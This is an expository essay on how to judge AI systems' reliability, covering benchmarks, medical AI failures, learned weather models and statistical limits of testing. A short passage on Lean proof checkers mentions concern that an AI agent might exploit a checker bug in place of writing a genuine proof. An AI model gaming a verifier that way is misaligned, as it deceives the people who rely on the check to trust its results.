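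The distinction is easy to abuse, because defenders of language models can blame every failure on an obstacle and critics can attribute every success to a shortcut. No result then counts against either side. To avoid this, each side has to make a prediction. If an obstacle caused a failure, removing it should help. When Kelly and colleagues let one of Google's models reason for longer, its mathematical mistakes nearly disappeared but most of its visual ones remained, so lack of thinking time can't explain the remaining visual mistakes.

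A hospital deciding whether to trust a model today needs to know its performance, because a patient gains nothing from a model that could have given the right answer but didn't. Competence matters more to people trying to improve the model. They may be able to remove an obstacle to performance with better tools or more computing time, but a missing ability may require new training.

### Holding people to the same standard

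People also fail when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue that critics of language models compare them with an idealised human who reasons from abstract world models. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers, and gave them to 142 people and 46 language models. In one question, roughly paraphrased, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

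People got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%. Small details mattered a great deal. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so about stew. Language models were sensitive to them too. Across types of question, the answers of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model that got 61% right, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. People didn't seem to be guessing, since a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and even defended them.

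Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. In the scenario "The painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around," changing "north" to "south" changes the right answer, but changing "painting" to "mountain" does not. The researchers ran the altered versions and copied each head's activity into the original run to see which change affected the model's answer more through that head. This let them separate the heads that respond mainly to the abstract relation from those that respond mainly to the content.

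When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the content-sensitive heads, the models' answers became much less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads made less difference than switching off random ones. They conclude that everyday causal reasoning, in people as well as in language models, relies heavily on pattern matching, by which they mean responding to everything in a situation rather than applying an abstract rule to it. They don't deny that people and models can also represent the abstract structure.

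Some of the human answers marked wrong may not be mistakes. Listeners normally assume that a speaker who mentions a stove has a reason to, so they may infer that the soup is on it. The paper's appendix also lists a wrong answer as correct in one example, where a box to the east of Ali is supposedly to the west after Ali turns around. If that is more than a misprint, it would have distorted some of the scores.

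The attention-head experiment also does more to explain the mistakes that people and models share than their right answers, because it mainly measured how closely the models resembled people. The researchers did not look inside the most accurate models, which resembled people less, and they have only the answers from people.

Even so, the study undermines the common argument that sensitivity to irrelevant details proves language models can't reason, because it would prove the same about people. Critics could respond by showing that people make such mistakes less often, but only 32% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with a human baseline.

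None of this makes a language model safe to rely on. A hospital would compare it with a trained doctor, not with people paid to answer questions online, and a doctor has colleagues who may catch her mistakes. A second opinion helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. The 46 models often failed on the same questions, so asking a second model may add little, although asking a second person wouldn't have helped on the stew question either.

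### From exam scores to paid work

Testing models on the work people want them to do can avoid many of these problems. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis, mostly from professionals who had already done them for clients. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Three people then vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers keep 230 of the projects secret to prevent contamination.

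In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, although leading models were already doing very well on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. Agents delivered corrupted files, drawings that looked like a child's, and in one case an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that spans many academic subjects:

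| | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

The best model on the exam was also the best at the projects, but otherwise the exam was a poor guide to project performance. GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on the exam but 3 points higher on the projects, though with so few projects that 3-point difference could be due to chance. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by about an eighth, while the share of successful projects more than doubled.

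The 2.5% was an equally poor guide to what agents could do a year later. The rise came partly from better models, but Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that its mid-2026 tests also used better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project.

Even this test doesn't fully show how useful a system would be in practice. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such benchmarks to track real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, so a perfect score wouldn't mean agents could replace freelancers altogether.

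The index also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. A bad logo does little, because the client can reject it. Reviewers may also miss failures. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, which is enough to notice that a video stops after eight seconds. But a report on the kidney-stone records could confidently recommend treatment B, with correct arithmetic and clear charts. A reviewer would probably accept it unless the freelancer's version or their own knowledge made them ask how the doctors had chosen their patients.

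## Evidence from use in medicine and weather forecasting

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s planned to use neural networks on pneumonia patients. They abandoned the networks because of what they learned when they asked how doctors had treated the patients in their records.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

The researchers wanted to predict each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, did so 77% of the time.

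A third program learned explicit rules from the records. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

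Some invented numbers illustrate why the rule was both accurate and dangerous. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. Like a program given only the raw kidney-stone figures, one that predicts 5% for asthma patients will be right as long as hospitals keep treating them as before. But the hospital wants to know whom it can safely send home. For that it needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is 20%, and the program gives P(death | asthma) under existing care, which is 5%. If the hospital sent asthma patients home based on the 5% figure, four times as many of them would die.

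The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the rule about asthma because the simpler methods had, but nobody confirmed it. They knew how to correct the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So they chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma rule too but let a person see the weight and change it.

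Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of the patients with a newer method that graphs how each fact affects the predicted risk. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The new method, though readable, predicted slightly better than logistic regression and random forests. But a reader needs to know enough medicine to notice when a graph is surprising.

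This case is a problem for people who would base trust on testing alone. A trial that sent randomly chosen asthma patients home would have exposed the mistake, but it would have killed some of them. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Hospitals therefore often can't run the most informative test, and someone has to use knowledge of how doctors work to anticipate the problem.

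### Marks on X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams announced that their neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, whereas the asthma rule at least reflected something medical. The networks looked accurate but failed in new hospitals.

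The way developers had collected the images made this likely. They often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives text annotations and the patient's position as examples of such cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that even sharpness and contrast each separated the COVID-19 images from the others in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals had put together.

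Testing at another hospital exposed the problem with these networks, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such testing isn't enough, because a shortcut may also work at the second hospital. If both hospitals use a portable X-ray machine for their sickest patients, for example, a network that recognises the machine will do well at both.

Neither of these past cases involved a language model. Language models are trained on medical textbooks as well as patient data, so they could in principle avoid the asthma mistake. It is harder to say whether they use that knowledge on unfamiliar questions.

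### Exam questions without the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician judged that 68 of the altered questions still had a clear answer. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning first.

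| | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% (63 of 68) | 84% (57 of 68) |
| o3-mini | 96% (65 of 68) | 79% (54 of 68) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85% to 93% | 49% to 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% (55 of 68) | 43% (29 of 68) |

(The paper's text and table disagree about which of the three models in the third row had which drop.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. They conclude that the drops suggest the models rely on familiar answer patterns.

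But the altered questions are also harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Someone who is fairly sure that a rash is harmless can pick "Reassurance" when it is on the list. Without that option, they must be confident enough to reject every remaining treatment. A student with a sound but incomplete knowledge of medicine would also lose marks, and the study didn't test any students or doctors. About a third of the altered questions failed the clinician's check, which supports this concern.

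Even on this more generous reading, a model that picks the most plausible treatment on offer when none is appropriate could harm patients. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that developers had trained to reason at length, fell the least. This fits what Kelly and colleagues found when they let a model think for longer about mathematics. All six models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would do.

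### People who ask a chatbot

An exam question contains all the facts the examiner considers relevant, but a sick person has to decide which facts to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

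When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The problem therefore arose in the conversations. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and in other cases the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the participant didn't include it in their answer. These failures aren't evidence that the models lacked a causal model, because the same models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full description. The 94.9% figure doesn't show that they had one either, because association alone may be enough, as in Claude's preeclampsia case.

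The models scored 56.3% when choosing a course of action on their own, a separate weakness that conversation cannot explain. Deciding between waiting and calling an ambulance requires judging what will happen if one waits, which is closer to a causal question than naming the disease is. But people disagree about how cautious such advice should be, so a wrong answer might reflect a different threshold for caution rather than a mistake about the illness.

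The study's most general result is that neither medical exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly people would do with the chatbots. A hospital that looked only at the 94.9% figure would have expected the chatbots to be very useful.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Language models may help more when the person using them has medical training. Penda Health runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Its first computer assistant used decision trees, which reminded clinicians how to handle some common conditions but couldn't cover the variety of problems patients brought. Penda then built AI Consult, which uses a language model. In the first version, clinicians had to ask for feedback on a visit, and Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases for safety before developing it further.

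*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, evaluated a later version of AI Consult that ran on GPT-4o. The tool checked the clinician's notes in the background during each visit and raised an alert when it detected a possible mistake. The clinician decided whether to act on the alert. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors reviewed the records of several thousand visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

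This is much better evidence of usefulness than any exam score, because it comes from ordinary clinics with real patients. But the reviewers judged clinicians' notes, so a tool that encourages fuller notes could make care look better than it was. Patients who later reported how they felt did about equally well in both groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also had an interest in the result.

The clinicians in Nairobi saw the patient, formed their own view and judged each alert, so a bad suggestion could do harm only if they failed to catch it. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could rely on the tool without such checks, which the chatbot users in Bean's study couldn't provide. Medical training may not fully explain the better result in Nairobi, because the two studies also differ in their tasks, countries and measures.

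### Forecasts without equations

Weather forecasting offers far more field evidence. A conventional weather model starts with an estimate of the current atmosphere on a grid, then solves equations for motion, heat and moisture to predict how it will change. A learned weather model instead uses a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

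Such a network is a world model in the formal sense, except that it includes no actions. It is not programmed with the laws of physics, but it receives some physics indirectly through its training data. These usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most learned weather models also need a physics-based system to estimate the current weather.

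The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model daily on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. According to ECMWF (2025), the learned model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the learned system's errors were 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based system's for most variables, at up to 15 days ahead. It was also substantially better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, though it tended to underestimate their strength. The physics-based system still provides finer detail, with a grid spacing of 9 km compared with the learned system's 31 km.

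### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

A network could achieve such averages by learning which weather maps tend to follow one another. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, looked for something deeper in Pangu-Weather, an early learned model. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and changed one part of it. Let N be the network, x̄ the average atmosphere and f any extra heating. Each new state was then

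x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

The term in brackets is the change the network predicts for the undisturbed average. Subtracting it holds that average constant, so any remaining change must come from the disturbance.

Hakim and Masanam expected the experiments to fail, with a change over the Pacific instantly affecting the weather in Europe, because nothing in the training prevented this. In every experiment, the effects instead spread outward from the disturbance, much as they do in theory and observations.

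In the first experiment, the researchers warmed the tropical atmosphere by 0.1°C per day. Waves developed slowly and reached both hemispheres, with a stronger response in the winter hemisphere. In the second, a dip in the pressure pattern off Japan grew into storms with realistic fronts. In the third, they created an area of low pressure several kilometres up but left the winds unchanged, a combination that hardly ever occurs in nature. Air first rushed towards the low. The Earth's rotation then turned it, and after about six hours it flowed around the low, as it does in real weather.

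The last experiment placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those with a pressure deficit below about 5 hectopascals (hPa) faded, while stronger ones became hurricanes. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, the hurricane decayed.

These are interventions in Pearl's sense, and the network mostly predicted their effects correctly. The moisture experiment is the weakest evidence, because a network that had learned only that hurricanes don't occur in dry air would give the same answer. The experiment with the unbalanced low is stronger evidence, because the network had to predict a whole sequence of changes correctly from a starting point unlike its training data. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves, and the agreement with published studies is qualitative, because they compared the results by eye instead of running a physics-based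 model on the same disturbances.

The weather data, like the Othello games, leave out very little, which plausibly explains why a network could learn the effects of interventions from them when a program could not do so from data on pneumonia patients. Over a few hours, the next state of the atmosphere depends mostly on the present one, which the network receives almost in full, and no one intervenes in response to the state of the weather, as doctors do with patients.

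### Storms stronger than any in training

Realistic responses to small disturbances don't guarantee good forecasts of large ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by controlling a network's training data. They trained one version of a learned model, FourCastNet, on all the data from 1979 to 2015. They trained another without any sample that had a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which excluded nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or above (lower pressure means a stronger storm). This removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept.

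They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa. The networks trained on strong storms predicted these fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The network trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this network predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts showed a moderate storm where a devastating one was developing, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecasts were unreliable.

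The network trained with data removed at random did as well as the one trained on everything, so the amount of data can't explain the failure. The network trained without strong storms had still seen plenty of very low pressure in winter storms outside the tropics, which work differently, but this exposure didn't help.

Training on strong cyclones from other parts of the tropics did help. Sun and colleagues trained more versions of the network on data that left out strong cyclones in either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic but kept those in other oceans. These versions predicted that storms in the affected region would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. The network had therefore learned something about strong tropical cyclones that wasn't tied to one place. But it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, which someone who understood the physics might be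 able to do.

The researchers also checked a basic physical rule. Above the lowest layer of a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances two effects of the wind's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the circling wind, and f here the effect of the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this rule within about 200 km of the centre, both with and without strong storms in the training data. So the version trained on everything could predict a storm's strength fairly well without respecting the balance of forces that holds the storm together.

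Sun and colleagues show that a learned weather model can produce accurate global forecasts and physically sensible tracks yet still fail on events outside its training data. Their evidence comes from FourCastNet, an older design, and they only speculate that newer models would fail in the same way.

### Record heat and the right kind of test

Researchers can also test forecasting models on real weather that breaks records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which a place broke its record since 1979 for that calendar month. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places. Most of the learned models had smaller errors over the whole year than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution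 physics-based forecast, but HRES was better on the record-breaking cases at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors also grew steadily with the margin by which a record was broken, as though there were a soft limit on how extreme their predictions could be.

Zhang and colleagues saw this as strong evidence that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In October 2026, two groups argued that much of the effect came from how the comparison was made.

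The learned models in Zhang's study each gave a single number and were trained to minimize squared error, which is smallest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. The best forecast by this measure is 38°C. On days when the record is broken, that forecast is always 2°C too low, even though it is based on the correct probabilities. HRES doesn't average the possible outcomes, so it will sometimes forecast 40°C. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by also selecting cases where the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES still performed better.

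*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles instead. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, it gives a probability p of 20%. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't, so a lower score is better. In three-day forecasts of 2022 heat records, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and Google's GenCast scored 21% lower.

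| | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39% to 45% |
| Physics-based ensemble with statistical correction | 9% to 16% |
| GenCast | 11% to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9% to 17% |

The second row shows that a simple statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses, partly by making it predict records too often. The corrected ensemble's Brier score was still worse than those of both learned models.

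Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reached a similar conclusion with four learned ensembles, which kept their lead for temperatures well beyond the old records but had mixed results for wind. This doesn't contradict Sun's experiment, which removed strong storms from the entire tropics. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a new record in one place may resemble weather that the model has seen in another.

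Both groups also found that which model does better can depend on the data used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 heat records and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The learned models clearly did better against one reconstruction and had mixed results against the other. They also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, although 50% to 52% of the stations' records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A grid cell many kilometres wide can't match every thermometer, but somebody planning for a heatwave would still want to know that every forecast in an ensemble can be too low.

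### What an average leaves out

Tropical cyclones cover about 0.5% of the world's grid points at a time. If a model's typical error is e everywhere else and twice that near cyclones, its average error is

0.995 × e + 0.005 × 2e = 1.005e.

Doubling the error in the most dangerous places raises the average error by half a percent. A model with that flaw would still look like a great improvement if its errors were 10% lower elsewhere. In Sun's experiment, removing all the strong storms from the training data barely changed global accuracy.

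Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, measured the same effect with two learned ensembles, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. Their scores differed by about 1% over the whole globe but by 3% to 5% around cyclones. GenCast scored better around cyclones but underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did for roughly the first six days, a weakness that even the local score did not reflect.

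WeatherNext 2 predicted location more accurately than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, it underestimated peak winds, for which the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

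A score designed for extremes can hide errors too. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one that counts both missed records and false alarms. For heat far beyond the old record (by two standard deviations of local variability), WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. But such heat occurred in only 28 cases, and in those its forecasts were 18% worse. Its advantage came from the many other cases, in which it correctly gave such heat a low probability. Avoiding false alarms is valuable because people stop heeding warnings that are usually wrong, but a city preparing for a deadly heatwave needs to know both the overall score and the score for cases when the heat occurred.

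Developers can fix some of these weaknesses once someone has measured them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google has run live since June 2025. Its developers trained it on global weather data and on a catalogue of nearly 5,000 cyclones that records their actual wind speeds. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It also predicted wind speed three days ahead more accurately than a specialised physics-based model from the US government.

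WeatherNext Cyclones does less well on storms that strengthen very quickly, which are among the most dangerous. Alet and colleagues score these forecasts by dividing the correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. The system raised the score from just below 0.3 to 0.5, which still means one false alarm or miss for every correct warning.

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have begun to use WeatherNext Cyclones in combination with other models. In a simulation, adding it to the combination reduced errors in position by 28% on average and errors in wind speed by 6%. It helped partly because its mistakes differed from those of the physics-based models. Those models also remained useful, especially for wind speed.

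### Checking forecasts and checking treatments

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, and acting on them doesn't change the weather. Evacuating a city, for example, doesn't change a hurricane's path. Forecasters can therefore score every prediction against what happened, and a network only needs to learn how the atmosphere behaves when left alone. When a hospital acts on a prediction, however, it changes the outcome. If doctors send an asthma patient to intensive care, nobody finds out what would have happened at home.

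This is why medicine needs trials, and why a long record of accurate predictions deserves less weight there than in weather forecasting. But trials are slow. Bean's study, published in February 2026, tested models from 2024, which few people would now choose, and the Penda study used GPT-4o, which is just as old. Newer models may not have the problems these studies found, or may have new ones. The weather evidence is also dated, since both October 2026 comparisons used forecasts for 2022 and ECMWF has since improved the resolution of its physics-based ensemble.

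Field evidence also seldom shows why a system failed. Learned models might underestimate a cyclone's winds because they lack the physics, because their training rewards averages, or because ERA5 itself understates those winds. The success of WeatherNext Cyclones suggests that the data were a large part of the problem. Its cyclone catalogue takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with some 20 terabytes of global weather data. Sun and colleagues could identify the cause of their network's failure because they retrained it 25 times with different storms left out. Only a few companies could afford to do this with a leading language model, so a hospital that finds an error in one usually can't tell whether the cause was a gap in the data, a shortcut or the lack of a causal model.

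## Ways to rely on a system whose reasoning is unknown

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London (2019) used these examples to argue that people can reasonably rely on a medical AI system without knowing how it reaches its answers, provided that careful tests show the answers are good.

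### Trusting what works

London also argues that a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to gentler operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than people who didn't. Insisting on an explanation before trusting a treatment would not have kept doctors from performing the mastectomies, and it would have led them to reject aspirin.

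The general philosophical view behind this argument is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism is one version.

The argument is strongest when the test is a randomised trial. If researchers randomly choose which clinics get an AI tool, the difference in patients' health between clinics with and without it estimates the causal effect of using the tool. This holds even if nothing inside the tool represents causes. A hospital that only wants to know whether to adopt the tool may need nothing more.

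London's argument justifies trust in a system only for uses that have been tested. In the asthma case, he says, the prediction of low risk was correct under existing care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. He wants regulators to approve a system for particular decisions, as they approve a drug for particular diseases, and to discourage untested uses.

The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and human bodies process it in much the same way, so a trial in one country helps predict how patients in another will respond. A language model receives a different input each time, and its developer may replace it within months.

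### What a clean record proves

A clean record of n independent cases limits how high a system's failure rate p is likely to be. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, testers need about 300,000 cases without a failure, or about 474,000 cases in all if one fails. The Nairobi study covered 39,849 visits. Even with no failures, that many visits could only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 13,000.

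Testers can't reach these numbers by repeating similar cases. Kelly and colleagues found that the best models' errors are concentrated in a few questions, which they get wrong nearly every time. If 300,000 test cases consist of 3,000 questions asked 100 times each, and the system always answers the same question the same way, the testers have effectively run only 3,000 trials, so the bound is 1 in 1,000.

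A change in conditions is a more serious problem. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of patient, who makes up one in a million of the population the testers sample. There is a 74% chance (e^−0.3) that 300,000 test cases will include no such patient. If they include none, the testers conclude, correctly, that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases in that population. But if a hospital uses it on a ward where one patient in a hundred is of this kind, it will fail in at least 1% of cases. Further tests on the original population would tighten the testers' bound without making it apply to the ward.

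If kind k makes up a share w_k of cases and the system fails on a share p_k of them, its overall failure rate is Σ w_k p_k. As long as no kind becomes more than c times as common, this rate can rise by at most a factor of c. Someone who knows c can therefore still use the old record to bound the new failure rate.

However, the p_k must also stay the same, and in the asthma example, sending patients home would have changed them. Somebody has to know what has changed and what depends on it to judge whether an old record still applies, even if the system has no causal model.

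*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the hospital-records software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do that when they suspect sepsis, so the input helped the tool identify cases in old records but came too late to warn anyone.

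### Checking the answer instead of the reasoner

Users don't need to estimate a system's failure rate if they can check every answer. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. A checker such as Lean's applies the same test whether a proof came from a careful mathematician or from lucky guesswork, so even a system that usually gets its proofs wrong is safe to use. If an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed such a checker, mathematicians could accept it within a day.

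They still had to trust the checker, which is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in newly discovered bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a genuine proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being told to. Lean users can now run a proof through many independently written checkers, including a formally verified one that Breitner created.

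It is harder to make sure that a formal statement says what people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of a well-known theorem, that every continuous function f on a compact set K reaches a maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points.) In words, they read:

- A: If K is compact and not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
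- B: The same, but without the condition that K is not empty.
- C: If K is compact, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Version A is right. Version B is false, since an empty set contains no x. Version C is true but trivial, because one can always choose x = y. Lean would accept a proof of C, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed the theorem.

Such mistakes were common in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tested translations of 227 university-level statements. One AI agent wrote valid Lean code for 87.2% of them, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. The judges also rejected some good translations. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, accepted 83% of translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own.

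*FaithformBench* (2026) describes another danger, silent correction, in which a translation turns an invalid step into a valid one. Someone checking their own argument would then learn that a different argument is correct. For *M2F* (2026), which translates textbooks and papers into Lean, a human expert rather than a language model compared the translated statements with the originals, because a model that reviews translations may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote them.

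For the Riemann hypothesis, this part was manageable because people had to examine only a short definition rather than 17 million lines of proof. Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the new proof proves exactly that statement.

The same method can cover part of a causal question. A computer could check a proof that treatment A has the higher success rate if stone size is the only confounder. But it couldn't check whether stone size is the only confounder, because that depends on how the doctors in a particular hospital chose treatments.

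### When nobody can check quickly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports similar results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. When METR had models design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

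Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it. Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and that the usual training methods also work on these tasks but take longer.

Todd may well be right about what AI systems will be able to do, but users need a way to find out whether a particular system can do it. Suppose a system became excellent at choosing economic policies. A government might have to wait a year or more to see the result of each choice, and it would never see what the rejected policy would have done. Even if the government could tell success from failure, at one result a year it would need 300 years without a failure to show that the system's failure rate is below 1%.

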